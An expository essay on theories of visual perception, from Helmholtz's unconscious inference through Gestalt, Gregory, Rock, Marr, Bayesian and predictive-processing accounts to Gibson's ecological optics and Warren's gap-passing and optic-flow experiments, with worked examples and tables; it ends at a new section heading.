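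### Why knowing better does not help

Someone who knows that a finger is pressing on the eye still sees the light by the nose. In the *Handbook*, Helmholtz explained that unconscious conclusions are irresistible because they are not free acts of conscious thought. The person cannot re-examine the premises, having forgotten the experiences behind them, and has no separate conclusion to take back. In a passage that Patton translates, remembered images and present sensations combine into one image that imposes itself "with compelling force", and the perceiver cannot tell which part came from memory. Helmholtz compared this with hearing one's mother tongue. A German child who grew up among French people would not understand German, so the meanings are learned, yet an adult understands them without effort and cannot say which examples taught them.

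But knowledge does sometimes change what people see. Patton quotes Helmholtz on scenes in poor light, where a viewer may mistake a distant light for a near one and fail to make sense of the whole. Once the viewer realises what is there, the scene makes sense and the earlier impression does not come back. Both cases fit Helmholtz's rule, because a distant light would normally produce the same impression, while a finger on the eyeball would not.

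Helmholtz used changes like this to separate sensation from what experience adds. In Patton's translation, his principle is that nothing counts as sensation if factors "demonstrably given in experience" can override it and turn it into its opposite. By this test, qualities such as colour are sensations, while most of what people see of space comes from experience and practice. But an inborn mechanism that combined several cues would also let one cue override another, so the test is not decisive. The physiologist Ewald Hering, Helmholtz's main opponent, explained spatial vision by inborn mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two men agreed on the empirical results but differed over how the brain resolves two retinal images into one. De Kock reports that Helmholtz reluctantly admitted he could not refute the rival theory with the facts then available.

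### The trouble with the name

By 1878 Helmholtz was avoiding the term "unconscious inferences", he said, to prevent confusion with an idea of the same name held by the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers, which he thought "wholly unclear and unjustified". He still believed that the process took place and that it had premises, and he still regarded it as the foundation of everything properly called thought. In a paper of 1894, the year he died, he accepted the name again within certain limits. His wording had been cautious from the start, since in 1867 he said only that the process resembles an inference in its results.

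Others objected to the idea as well as the name. Wilhelm Wundt, once Helmholtz's assistant, proposed a similar theory around the same time, in the 1850s, but De Kock notes that he later gave it up. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), agreed that past experience contributes to perception, and even called a pure sensation "an abstraction never realized in adult life". But he thought it contributes by organising the brain so that a sensation immediately arouses the idea of the thing, and he saw no need for an unconscious step of reasoning in between. Helmholtz's theory and James's make many of the same predictions, which is one reason the debate over whether the process is literally inference has lasted so long.

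### The Gestalt dissent

In 1913 Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, published an attack on unnoticed sensations and unconscious judgements. His target was an assumption he named the constancy hypothesis, which Koffka stated as the rule "that the sensation is a direct and definite function of the stimulus". Sundqvist (2007), in *The Gestalt according to the Berlin School*, divides it into three claims: only local stimulation determines the sensation, the same stimulation of the same spot always produces the same sensation, and a gradual change in the stimulation brings a gradual change in the sensation. Despite its name, the hypothesis conflicts with the fact that things seem to keep a constant size.

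Suppose a man 1.8 m tall walks from 5 m to 10 m away from a viewer. The angle he fills drops from about 20 degrees to about 10, so on the constancy hypothesis the sensation of his height should shrink by half. But he does not look half as tall as before. Defenders of the hypothesis replied that the sensation does shrink, but the viewer doesn't notice because an unconscious judgement corrects it. Köhler objected that no observation could count against such a theory, because whenever people didn't see what the hypothesis predicted, its defenders could attribute the difference to an unnoticed sensation and a hidden judgement. Sundqvist calls this an "explain-away strategy". Koffka (1928) thought that orthodox psychology had rejected unconscious ideas, then brought back much of their content as ideas that were conscious but unnoticed.

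The objection is a good one when only the theory supports the hidden sensation, but Helmholtz sometimes had other evidence. In a passage Patton translates, he observes that people see double most things that are nearer or farther than the point they are looking at, and are amazed when someone first makes them aware of it. Anyone can check this by holding up a finger and looking past it. Köhler could answer that looking this way creates a new experience rather than revealing one that was already there. His objection also has less force against a theory that treats the premises as signals in the nervous system, not as conscious sensations.

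The Gestalt psychologists explained perception by organisation instead of inference. If the gaps in a row of dots are alternately 1 cm and 3 cm, people see pairs of dots without having to reason that the close ones belong together. Köhler thought that processes in the brain interact and settle into a stable pattern, as a soap bubble settles into a sphere. According to the encyclopedia article *Gestalt Theory*, the school also rejected the vitalists' appeal to "higher and undefined agencies".

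The Gestalt psychologists still took the stimulus to be poor. In *Gestalt Psychology*, Köhler (1929) warned against an "experience error", in which psychologists credit the light at the eye with the organisation they find in their own experience. He held that the retina receives only separate points of stimulation, and that nothing there joins the dots into pairs. Koffka's puzzle about rich effects and poor causes, from his *Principles of Gestalt Psychology* (1935), rests on the same view. He asked why things look as they do, and rejected the answer that they look that way because the proximal stimuli are what they are. He argued instead that the stimuli give rise to an organisation in the brain. He therefore accepted that the perceiver must add something but denied that inference adds it. Gibson, who had been Koffka's colleague, later questioned this description of the stimulus.

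Organisation is a better explanation of why people see something definite than of why what they see is mostly right. A soap bubble becomes round because of forces in the film, not because anything outside it is round. A brain that settled into simple patterns in the same way would produce orderly perceptions, but not necessarily accurate ones. Egan suggests that grouping nearby elements usually gives the right result because objects hold together, so neighbouring parts of an image often come from one object. Köhler's theory of electrical fields in the brain gave no reason to expect perceived groups to match real objects, and later research found no evidence that such fields play a part in perception.

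## What do modern theories say is added, and how?

Helmholtz held that the perceiver adds a generalisation drawn from past cases it no longer remembers. He left much unsaid about how the visual system chooses between conflicting generalisations, or what kind of thing it stores. Theories since the 1960s give more definite answers but disagree about whether perception adds knowledge of particular objects, a general assumption about the world, a set of probabilities or a model that generates predictions.

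### Gregory's hypotheses

Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, gave two reasons why vision needs knowledge. Retinal images are ambiguous about size, shape and distance, and the eyes cannot signal many properties that matter for behaviour, such as whether a thing is hard, heavy, hot or edible. People reach for a pan or a peach with definite expectations about these hidden properties, though in principle a viewer could have no opinion about them, just as a viewer could have no opinion about the back of a cup.

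Gregory regarded perceptions as similar to the predictive hypotheses of science. In *Perceptions as hypotheses* (1980) he compared the senses to instruments such as radio telescopes, whose signals yield useful data only with the help of assumptions. A perceptual hypothesis predicts properties that the perceiver has not sensed, as well as events a short time ahead. Nerve signals take time to arrive, and a ball travelling at 20 m per second moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, so a catcher who relied on the latest signal alone would reach for the wrong place.

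Gregory divided the added knowledge into two kinds. "Top-down" knowledge is about particular kinds of object, such as the knowledge that faces bulge outwards. "Sideways" rules, which include perspective and the Gestalt laws of grouping, apply to every object and scene. Köhler had explained grouping by forces in the brain, but Gregory treated it as the use of rules that mislead only when an object is unusual.

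Gregory's main evidence for top-down knowledge was the hollow mask. Seen from the inside, a mask looks like an ordinary face, although the shading and the difference between the two eyes' images indicate a hollow. Viewers see the hollow only when they come within about a metre, and the face bulges out again when they step back. Gregory noted that people also have a weaker tendency to see any object as convex. But the illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, and a general preference for convex shapes would affect a mask equally either way up, so something about upright faces in particular must contribute. The physiologist Horace Barlow still preferred to explain the effect by regularities in the signals from the eyes, an explanation Gregory would accept only for very general features such as contrast at edges.

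Viewers still see a bulging face when they know the mask is hollow. Gregory concluded that perceptual and conceptual knowledge are largely separate. He argued that perception has to work in a fraction of a second, and that people whose beliefs determined what they saw would be blind to anything unexpected. This separation explains why illusions persist, but it stretches the word "knowledge", because viewers cannot state or correct what they know perceptually. It counts as knowledge mainly because it is about faces and is usually right.

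### Rock's problem-solving

Gregory said more about what a perceptual hypothesis contains than about how the visual system arrives at one. The American psychologist Irvin Rock tried to describe the steps. Rock and Smith (1981), in *Alternative Solutions to Kinetic Stimulus Transformations*, applied Rock's account to the kinetic depth effect, which Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell had described in 1953. Wallach and O'Connell rotated thin wire objects behind a screen so that viewers saw only the shadows. The shadows were flat and changed shape, but viewers typically saw a solid object turning.

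On Rock and Smith's account, the visual system first generates hypotheses about what event could produce the changing pattern. For the shadow of a single rod, one hypothesis is that a line facing the viewer is changing in both length and tilt, and another is that a rod of constant length is turning in depth. The system then compares each hypothesis with the stimulus and rejects any that fails to account for the pattern or implies something the pattern lacks. For example, a horizontal line near the top of a blank page may suggest a horizon, but nobody sees a plain below it, because a real plain would produce other features. If several hypotheses survive, the system prefers one that does not depend on a coincidence.

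Rock and Smith tested the preference on 30 students in a dark room. Each student watched with one eye while a glowing line swung back and forth, always facing the student, behind a rectangular opening. The line was longer than the opening was high, so the visible part grew longer as the line tilted, much as the image of a rod turning in depth would. The students watched for a minute, then copied the motion with a piece of wire.

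Nine of the ten students who could not see the edges of the opening saw a rod turning in depth. When the edges glowed, only one of another ten did, and the other nine correctly saw a line swinging behind a window. The last ten saw an irregular glowing frame that the ends of the line never touched. Eight of them saw depth, so a frame alone does not eliminate the effect. Rock and Smith's explanation is that the ends of a rod turning in depth would follow the window's edges only by coincidence, whereas a longer line behind the window would have to appear to end there because the window cuts it off.

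A defender of direct perception could reply that the glowing edges added information about one thing hiding another. Rock and Smith answered that many changes to a display make no difference to what people see, so pointing out that the stimulus was different is not enough. The results show that the change in length and tilt does not by itself determine what people see, but they leave open whether the students' visual systems considered a turning rod and rejected it. A mechanism that responded to lines ending at visible edges could produce the same answers.

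In *Indirect Perception*, a later collection, Rock (1997) argued that one perception often depends on an earlier one. His example of grouping by nearness uses a lattice of small balls. Suppose the balls are 4 cm apart vertically and 5 cm apart horizontally. A viewer in front of the lattice sees columns. From 60 degrees to the side, the horizontal gaps shrink in the image to about 2.5 cm, so the images of the balls are closest together along the rows. Rock reports that in an experiment of this kind, people who could see the depth still saw columns. They grouped the balls by their perceived distances in space, so some perception of depth came before the grouping.

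Rock considered the objection that apparent depth and apparent lightness might simply occur together. He replied that the relation runs one way. Making two surfaces appear to lie at different depths changes their apparent lightness, but changing their lightness does not usually change their apparent depth. This is good evidence for a sequence of stages but weaker evidence for inference, because one stage can depend on another without being a conclusion drawn from it.

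Rock and Smith also disagreed with Helmholtz about learning. They thought the hypothesis that a rod is turning in depth might come from a person's experience of turning objects, but could equally be a product of evolution.

### Marr's assumptions

David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that early vision relies much on knowledge of particular objects. He allowed that such knowledge sometimes helps, but he was impressed by displays that contain nothing recognisable. In the 1960s Béla Julesz had made pairs of random-dot patterns that were identical except for a central square, which he shifted sideways in one of them. Each pattern alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different one, a square appears to float in front of the background. Knowledge of familiar objects cannot explain this, because neither pattern contains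 an object to recognise.

The visual system still has to work out which dots match, because any dot in one eye could match many in the other. If a row contains ten identical dots in each eye, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them off. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the world to choose among the pairings. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have only one partner. Matter also comes in cohesive objects, so neighbouring dots should mostly lie at similar depths, a condition that very few of the 3,628,800 pairings meet.

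Regularities of this kind are natural constraints, and Marr thought finding them was the critical step in explaining a visual process. The added information must leave a single solution in most cases. It must also be true, since people mostly see what is there. And it can't be specific to familiar objects, because people can also see the shapes of unfamiliar ones.

### How one assumption can fix a shape

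Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman gave the clearest demonstration that a general assumption can supply what the senses don't receive. He made a film of dots on two imaginary transparent cylinders, one inside the other, turning in opposite directions. Any single frame looks like a random scatter of dots, but when the film runs, viewers see two turning cylinders. The same frames could have come from endlessly many other arrangements, including a snowstorm whose flakes happened to drift in the right way.

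In *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion*, Ullman proposed that the visual system takes dots in groups of four and tests whether each group could belong to a rigid body, one whose parts stay the same distance from one another. His theorem concerns orthographic views, in which the lines of projection are parallel. This is a good approximation when an object is small compared with its distance from the viewer. If four points that do not lie in one plane move rigidly, three different orthographic views of them determine their shape and motion, except for a reflection that swaps near and far. The theorem applies only if the viewer already knows which dot in one view corresponds to which dot in the next.

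Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. If one of the four points is the origin, the positions of the other three give nine unknowns, three coordinates for each point. Each view after the first adds three more unknowns for the rotation since the first view. Every view provides six measurements, two for each of the three points.

| Views | Unknowns | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
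| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |

Two views are not enough to determine a rigid shape, even though they appear sufficient by this count. Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues (1989), in *Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion*, proved that if two views fit any rigid shape, they generally fit a continuous family of them. A deep object that turns a little can produce the same pair of pictures as a shallower one that turns more. For example, a knob that sticks out 10 cm from an upright axis, straight towards the viewer, moves about 1.7 cm sideways in the picture when it turns 10 degrees, as does a knob that sticks out 5 cm and turns 20 degrees. A third view removes this trade-off between depth and rotation.

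Three points in three views already provide as many measurements as unknowns, and Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007) show in *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision* that this narrows the possibilities to a finite number, typically 64. The fourth point reduces these to two, a shape and its mirror image. Further orthographic views cannot distinguish the two, so a viewer who sees one of them must be relying on something besides rigidity.

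The extra measurements also help check the assumption. Ullman showed that if four points are not moving rigidly together, the probability that three views of them will fit a rigid shape by chance is zero. Finding a rigid solution is therefore excellent evidence that the points are moving rigidly, but not proof. Bennett and colleagues point out that dots on a flat video screen can perfectly simulate a rigid solid, and nothing in the views rules this out. Ullman's result doesn't exclude this case because it applies only to accidental motions, and whoever made the display chose the dots' motions deliberately.

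Ullman's result shows that rigidity could resolve the ambiguity, but it does not show whether human vision uses rigidity in this way. Bennett and colleagues found that people who see only two frames of four points report a single rigid shape, although rigidity alone would allow a whole family of shapes. They suggested that the visual system may use further constraints. According to *Perceptual Biases in the Interpretation of Non-Rigid Shape Transformations from Motion*, researchers mostly studied rigid objects because they widely assumed that vision needs rigidity to recover a solid shape. But people also see the shapes of non-rigid objects, such as a clenching fist or a swimming fish.

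Ullman and Rock both deal with shape from motion, but their methods differ. Rock's perceiver proposes several events and compares them, whereas Ullman's solves a set of equations and never considers the snowstorm. Marr disliked procedures that guess first and test afterwards, and thought a visual process should avoid doing anything it might later have to undo.

### Bayes' rule and the shaded disc

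Ullman's visual system either finds a rigid solution or doesn't. Many regularities are less reliable than this. Light usually comes from above, for instance, but sometimes it comes from a campfire. Bayesian theories handle such regularities by giving them probabilities. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is

P(scene | stimulus) = P(stimulus | scene) × P(scene) ÷ P(stimulus),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(scene) is the prior, the probability of the scene before the present stimulus is taken into account. P(stimulus | scene) is the likelihood, the probability that this scene would produce this stimulus. The result on the left is the posterior. P(stimulus) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the scenes under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

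A bump lit from above can look like a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and so can a dent lit from below. Suppose bumps and dents are equally common, light comes from above nine times in ten, and its direction doesn't depend on the shape. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the two matching scenes each have a likelihood of 1 and the others have a likelihood of 0.

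| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.50, so the posterior probability of a bump is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. The image was equally likely given a bump or a dent, so the preference for a bump came entirely from the prior about light.

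The odds were 9 to 1 for a bump before the viewer touched the disc. What the viewer then feels is 20 times as likely if the disc is a dent as if it is a bump. If the errors of touch are independent of those of sight, the odds for a bump become 9 to 20, and its probability falls to 9/29, or about 0.31. The evidence from touch has outweighed the assumption about light, which has not changed.

Knowledge of particular objects enters the calculation in the same way. If the disc belongs to a surface on which nine marks out of ten are dents, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below each have a prior of 0.09, so the probability of a bump is 0.5. The calculation treats Gregory's top-down knowledge and sideways rules alike, as probabilities to be multiplied.

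Bayes' rule also gives a reason for Rock's dislike of coincidences. The ends of a rod turning in depth would only rarely travel along the edges of a window, so the likelihood of that pattern given such a rod is low. A long line behind the window would almost certainly produce it. The same reasoning applies to Ullman's dots. Suppose that only one moving group in ten is rigid, that a rigid group always passes the test, and that a non-rigid group passes by accident once in a thousand times. If a group passes, the probability that it is rigid is then about 0.99, even though most groups are not rigid.

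Bayes' rule compares only the scenes it is given. My table leaves out a flat disc with painted shading, which is what a reader looking at a printed picture of the disc is actually seeing. The rule doesn't generate this hypothesis, so a Bayesian theory needs a separate account of where the candidates come from, as Rock's theory did. It also needs a rule for turning probabilities into a perception, since people simply see a bump even when its calculated probability is nine-tenths. A common choice is to take the most probable scene.

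### Predictions down, errors up

The table had four rows, but one for a scene with 20 two-valued features would need more than a million, so calculating every posterior soon becomes impractical. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, present predictive processing as a way round this problem. The theory grew out of predictive coding, a data compression method. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a sender can predict each point from the one beside it and transmit only the differences.

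Predictive theories apply this idea to a hierarchy of processing stages in the brain. The higher stages hold estimates of what is in the world and use them to predict activity at the stages below. The lower stages compare the prediction with the actual activity and send the difference, the prediction error, back up. The higher stages then revise their estimates to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. The system only needs to calculate in the easy direction, from causes to effects, as in working out a visual angle from an object's width and distance.

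Wiese and Metzinger illustrate the strategy with a teacher who finds a rude note in blue ink. Three students use blue fountain pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher guesses that one of them is the culprit, has that student write out the same message, and compares the inks. If they differ, the teacher tries the next student. They point out that the brain could not test possible causes one at a time, because there are too many. It needs errors that show both whether its estimate is wrong and which way to change it.

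A single quantity is enough to show how reducing error can give a Bayesian answer. Suppose a perceiver expects an object to be 10 m away, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a signal from the eyes indicates 14 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, so the signal has a precision of 1 and the expectation a precision of 0.25. The system looks for the estimate that minimises

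1 × (14 − estimate)² + 0.25 × (estimate − 10)².

It can begin at 10 m and repeatedly adjust the estimate by a fifth of the difference between the two weighted errors. At the start the signal disagrees with the estimate by 4 m and the expectation does not disagree at all, so the estimate rises by 0.8 m to 10.8 m. On the next round the signal pulls upwards with a strength of 3.2 and the expectation pulls back with a strength of 0.2, which moves the estimate to 11.4 m. It continues to 11.85 m and settles at 13.2 m, where the two pulls balance. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same figure if both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution:

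(1 × 14 + 0.25 × 10) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 13.2.

In fog, the signal might have a standard deviation of 4 m, and the same procedure would give an estimate of 10.8 m, much closer to what the perceiver expected. Wiese and Metzinger report that many predictive theorists explain attention as a process that adjusts the estimated precision of signals and so changes how much influence their errors have.

Whether reducing error gives the same result as Bayes' rule depends on the shape of the probability distribution. A bell curve has one peak, but the distribution for the shaded disc has two, because a bump and a dent are both plausible while a surface halfway between them would be flat and unshaded. A system that adjusted its estimate in small steps could start near the dent and stay there, although the bump is nine times as probable. Reducing error and calculating a Bayesian posterior are therefore different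 processes that sometimes give the same result. This doesn't refute predictive theories, which can use other approximations.

Prediction errors can also change the system more slowly, by adjusting the connections that produce the predictions. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a small network of this kind on patches from five natural scenes. Its lower level came to respond to edges and bars, and its higher level to larger combinations of them. The network learned these features from the images, but Rao and Ballard had chosen its initial structure and learning rule, so it did not learn everything it added to its input.

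Predictive theories share some claims and differ on others. Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features that such theories may have, and treat only the first seven as necessary for what they call predictive processing. One of the seven is that the organism can also reduce error by acting, so that its sensations come to fit its predictions. The claim that the organism has no direct access to the world and must infer it is one of the disputed features, so a theorist can accept predictions and errors without accepting that perception is indirect. The framework describes computations rather than nerve cells, and researchers have proposed several ways the brain might carry them out.

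### How the answers differ

| Theory | What the perceiver adds | Learned or built in | Represented or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory | Knowledge of kinds of object, plus general rules | Largely learned | Represented, at least for objects |
| Rock | Candidate events and a preference against coincidence | Either | Candidates represented, preference possibly implicit |
| Marr and Ullman | General assumptions, such as rigidity | Built into the process, whatever its origin | Implicit in the calculation |
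| Bayesian theories | Priors and likelihoods, specific or general | Either | Left open by the mathematics |
| Predictive coding | A model that generates predictions | Learned within a given structure | Estimates represented, much of the model implicit in connections |

The hollow mask and the random-dot square show that vision need not always rely on specific knowledge or always on general assumptions. The mask illusion is stronger for an upright face than for an inverted one, while the floating square appears without any familiar object. Specific knowledge could also be innate, and general assumptions could be learned. For example, an animal could inherit a response to one particular predator, and a child could learn that light usually comes from above.

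Whether the perceiver represents what it adds matters most to the last step of the argument from poor stimulation, which holds that the addition is knowledge applied by inference. A computer program based on Ullman's theorem need not contain a statement that objects are rigid. Its equations give the right answer when objects are rigid, just as the device in the opening example gave the right width whenever an object stood 10 m away. Marr's theory does include representations of the image and the surfaces in view, but the assumption lies in the step from one representation to the other.

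The shaded disc allows for both possibilities. A perceiver might store a probability of 0.9 that light comes from above, which other processes can read and change. Or its visual system might simply have connections that turn "bright at the top" into "bump". Both perceivers see a bump in daylight. Beside a campfire, the first could lower the probability to 0.2 and see a dent, while the second would keep seeing a bump until something changed its connections.

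## Is the stimulation really too poor?

Gregory, Rock, Marr and the Bayesians disagree about what the perceiver adds, but they all start from the premise that a single image fits many scenes. Gibson accepted this premise but denied that people see by means of single images. He thought that the light available to a moving observer contains enough information to determine what is there.

### From the image to the optic array

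In an unpublished note, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, Gibson (1969) complained that psychologists use "information" for two different things, the impulses in the fibres of the optic nerve and structure in the light outside the observer. Gibson called this structured light the optic array, meaning the light that arrives at a point of observation from all directions. At a point in the middle of a kitchen, light from the window, the edge of the table and each floor tile arrives from a different direction, whether or not anyone is there to see it. A point one step to the left has a different array, and how the two differ depends on the layout of the kitchen.

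An eye takes in only part of the optic array at once, but it can turn, and the body can carry it to other points. Gibson described seeing as a cycle in which retinal input leads the eyes to adjust, which brings new input. He wrote that the information in the optic array "does not have to be interpreted", but conceded that if the nervous system had only a mosaic of points on the retina to go on, its information would be "very poor indeed".

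Light can guide an animal only through its receptors, so the richness of the optic array does not settle whether the stimulation is too poor. Gibson needed to show that patterns in the array reliably correspond to features of the world and that animals respond to them.

His candidates were invariants, relations in stimulation that stay the same while other aspects change. *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* stresses that both parts of such a relation can vary while the relation holds. For example, on level ground the horizon crosses standing objects at the height of the viewer's eyes. If those eyes are 1.6 m up, the horizon crosses a 2.4 m hedge two-thirds of the way to the top. As the viewer walks closer, the parts of the hedge above and below the horizon both take up more of the view, but their ratio stays the same.

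On level ground, only a hedge one and a half times as tall as the viewer's eye height produces that proportion. Gibson's followers call this relation specification, meaning that within an animal's environment, the pattern occurs only when a certain property of the world is present. Several patterns may specify the same property, though each pattern must go with only one. An ordinary cue is weaker because it goes with the property only most of the time. Warren recalls a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a simple neural network to catch a ball. The network learned faster once the correlation between its visual input and the ball's arrival point passed 0.90, and much faster still above 0.95.

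### What Warren's hypothesis claims

Warren condenses Gibson's position into an "Information Hypothesis", which holds that some pattern of stimulation, however complex, specifies each property of the environment that animals can perceive. The wording is Warren's, derived from statements Gibson made in the 1950s, with the word "perceivable" added.

The hypothesis does not imply that animals can perceive every physical property accurately, or that stimulation specifies every property of the environment. It also does not assume that vision evolved to detect the quantities physicists measure. *Clocks, events, and the ontology of perceiving and acting*, a 2026 statement of the ecological view, draws a similar limit. It reads Gibson as holding that perceiving informs animals about events on the scale of their own actions and about affordances, which are what the environment allows a particular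 animal to do.

The hypothesis covers only "perceivable" properties, which protects it from many counterexamples, perhaps too many. If people can perceive a property but nobody has found a pattern that specifies it, Warren can reply that researchers have not yet been clever or dogged enough. No single failure to find a pattern could refute the hypothesis, so it works better as a policy for research than as a finding. Experiments can, however, refute proposals about particular patterns.

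Specification also depends on the environment. Warren grants that the inverse problem may be logically ill-posed but argues that it can be "ecologically well-posed" where regularities such as gravity exclude most alternatives. This leaves open whether an animal that benefits from such a regularity thereby holds a prior about it.

### Seeing whether a gap is wide enough

Suppose two posts stand on level ground at some distance from a viewer, with a gap of width G between them. The viewer's eye height is E. The foot of the gap lies at an angle α below the horizon, and tan α is E divided by the distance. Half the gap fills an angle β, and tan β is half of G divided by the distance. When we divide one by the other, the distance cancels:

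G/E = 2 tan β ÷ tan α.

For an eye height of 1.6 m and a gap of 0.6 m seen from 5 m, α is about 17.7 degrees and β about 3.4 degrees. Their tangents are 0.32 and 0.06, so twice the tangent of β divided by the tangent of α is 0.375. From 10 m both tangents are half as large, so the ratio is unchanged. The gap's width in eye heights is therefore an invariant, and the viewer can get it without knowing the distance.

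The same formula distinguishes the two objects that fill 5.7 degrees. If both stand on the ground, the foot of the nearer one is farther below the horizon, and the formula gives widths of 0.625 and 1.25 eye heights, or 1 m and 2 m. A single still view that includes the ground therefore resolves the ambiguity in the visual angle, provided that the objects rest on the ground.

A defender of the argument can restore the ambiguity by supposing that objects float. Suppose a board 50 cm wide hangs 5 m away with its lower edge 80 cm above the ground. It fills the same 5.7 degrees, and its lower edge lines up with the ground 10 m away, so the formula wrongly gives its width as 1 m. But if the viewer steps 1 m forward, the board covers a metre of ground that was visible below it, which a stationary board standing on the ground would never do. The viewer's movement therefore distinguishes the two.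 A floating board could still deceive if it moved in step with the viewer, and psychologists have built other deceptive arrangements, such as the distorted Ames room. Warren's claim is about environments where objects mostly rest on the ground and nobody arranges them to deceive.

The horizon can be out of sight, but Warren notes that people can also judge eye level from the perspective of floors and walls, from differences between the two eyes' views, and from the sense of balance. Some of the information for the width of a gap may therefore come from the inner ear.

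### Walkers, judges and a raised floor

To get through a gap, a walker needs to know its width relative to their own body. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so the walker can use the ratio in the formula once they have learned from experience which values leave enough room.

In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang asked large and small adults to walk naturally through gaps of different widths. The large people began to turn their shoulders at wider gaps than the small people, but both groups began to turn when the gap was 1.3 times their shoulder width.

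In a second experiment, people judged whether they could walk through a gap without turning. The boundary was 1.16 shoulder widths for both groups, or about 0.29 eye heights. For someone with an eye height of 1.6 m, that is about 46 cm. The 0.6 m gap is 0.375 eye heights wide, which specifies it as passable.

In this experiment, some people made their judgements with one eye from a fixed position 5 m away, and others with both eyes while walking from 7 m to 5 m. The results were the same. This is good evidence that the stimulation was rich enough, but it doesn't support Gibson's emphasis on movement, because people did just as well using one eye and keeping still.

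In the third experiment, Warren and Whang raised the floor behind a screen that hid the change from the viewer. The foot of the gap then appeared closer to the horizon, which makes α smaller and the ratio larger. If the false floor is 20 cm high, a 43 cm gap is 0.31 times the height of the eyes above that floor but only 0.27 times the viewer's real eye height, so it should look passable when it would otherwise look too narrow. People did accept narrower gaps, and their boundary was 0.29 times the eye height above the false floor, compared with 0.28 over an ordinary floor.

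The raised floor is the strongest part of the study, because it changed the proposed information without changing the gap, and the judgements changed by about the predicted amount. This result does not rule out inference, because a viewer who assumed that the floor was level, worked out the distance from it and then calculated the width would make the same mistake. Warren and Whang's result does count against the first step of the argument from poor stimulation, the claim that the stimulus lacks what the viewer needs.

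More recent experiments suggest that the boundary is less stable than the figure of 1.3 implies. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, Schütz (2026) had 27 people walk between slalom poles in a room and another 21 walk through a virtual copy. Both groups walked straight through the wider gaps and turned below a critical width, but those in virtual reality began to turn at wider gaps. The critical width also depended on the order in which the gaps were presented. Of the earlier studies Schütz lists, two put the boundary at 1.30 and one at 1.10. Walkers in virtual reality often behave more cautiously, and caution could explain much of this variation. If so, people can learn from the ratio only how wide the gap is relative to their bodies, and they still have to decide how much room to leave.

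*A Waist-Mounted Interface for Mobile Viewpoint-Height Transformation Affecting Spatial Perception*, also from 2026, describes a device that changed the height from which people saw their surroundings as they walked. The change affected their decisions mostly for gaps close to the boundary between passable and impassable. The eye-height account predicts this, since a modest change in the ratio should alter a decision only when the ratio is near its critical value.

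### Where am I going?

Movement matters more when people judge which way they are travelling. Gibson defined optic flow as the pattern of change in the optic array at a moving point of observation. During the Second World War he led research on testing and training American pilots, and his team filmed landings from the nose of an aeroplane. On the film, everything streamed outwards from one point, the focus of expansion, which lay in the direction of travel. G. C. Grindley had drawn the same pattern in a classified British report of 1942, but it is uncertain when Gibson saw a copy.

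For an observer moving in a straight line past stationary objects, each point moves through the array at a rate of

speed × sin(angle from the direction of travel) ÷ distance.

A person who walks at 1.5 m per second past a post 10 m away and 20 degrees to the side sees it drift at about 2.9 degrees per second. A post in the same direction but 5 m away drifts twice as fast, and a post straight ahead doesn't drift.

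Animals can use flow without first working out the layout of the scene. Honeybees flying down a corridor keep to the middle, and M. V. Srinivasan suspected that they do this by equalising the flow on the two sides. He and his colleagues put stripes on the walls and moved those on one side, and the bees shifted away from the faster wall until the flow on the two sides matched. Warren and Andrew Duchon got the same result with people walking on a treadmill in a virtual hallway. If someone walks at 1 m per second down a hallway 3 m wide while the left wall slides backwards at 0.5 m per second, the flow is equal when they are 1.8 m from that wall and 1.2 m from the other. When both walls are still, as they normally are, the flow is equal in the middle.

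In 2001 Warren and four colleagues used virtual reality to test whether people steer by flow when they walk to a target. They displaced the focus of expansion by 10 degrees from the direction in which each person was actually walking. A person who steers by flow should bring the focus onto the target and travel straight to it through the virtual scene. Someone who walks towards where the target appears should see it drift to one side, keep correcting, and follow a curved path.

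With a single target in the dark, people followed the curved path. Their paths straightened as the experimenters added textured surfaces, and were straightest among many poles. People therefore used both flow and the direction of the target from their body, and relied more on flow when there was more of it.

The curved paths agree with a 1998 study in which Simon Rushton and colleagues argued that walkers steer by the target's direction and not by flow. Later experiments have supported both views. Warren concludes that how much walkers rely on each depends on how much flow the scene provides. Flow can therefore be good information for steering even though people can steer without it.

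A third possibility is that people use the movement of the target itself. In *Use of target drift in heading judgments*, Li, Rushton and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a single dot moves relative to the observer and nothing else is visible. In their last experiment, 20 people judged which way they were heading during simulated walking. When they were heading within 6 degrees of the target, their judgements varied less with the dot alone (a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees) than with the rest of the scene and no drift (2.1 degrees). When the target was farther to the side, the dot alone led to larger errors, averaging 4.4 degrees compared with 2.6. Li and colleagues concluded that it is unhelpful to ask which source of information dominates, because the usefulness of each depends on the scene and the task.

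Even a lone dot was a richer stimulus than it sounds, because the display gave each eye its own view. The drift differs slightly between the eyes, and this difference indicates how far to one side of the target the observer will pass, as a multiple of the distance between the eyes.

### How a bee could get a scale

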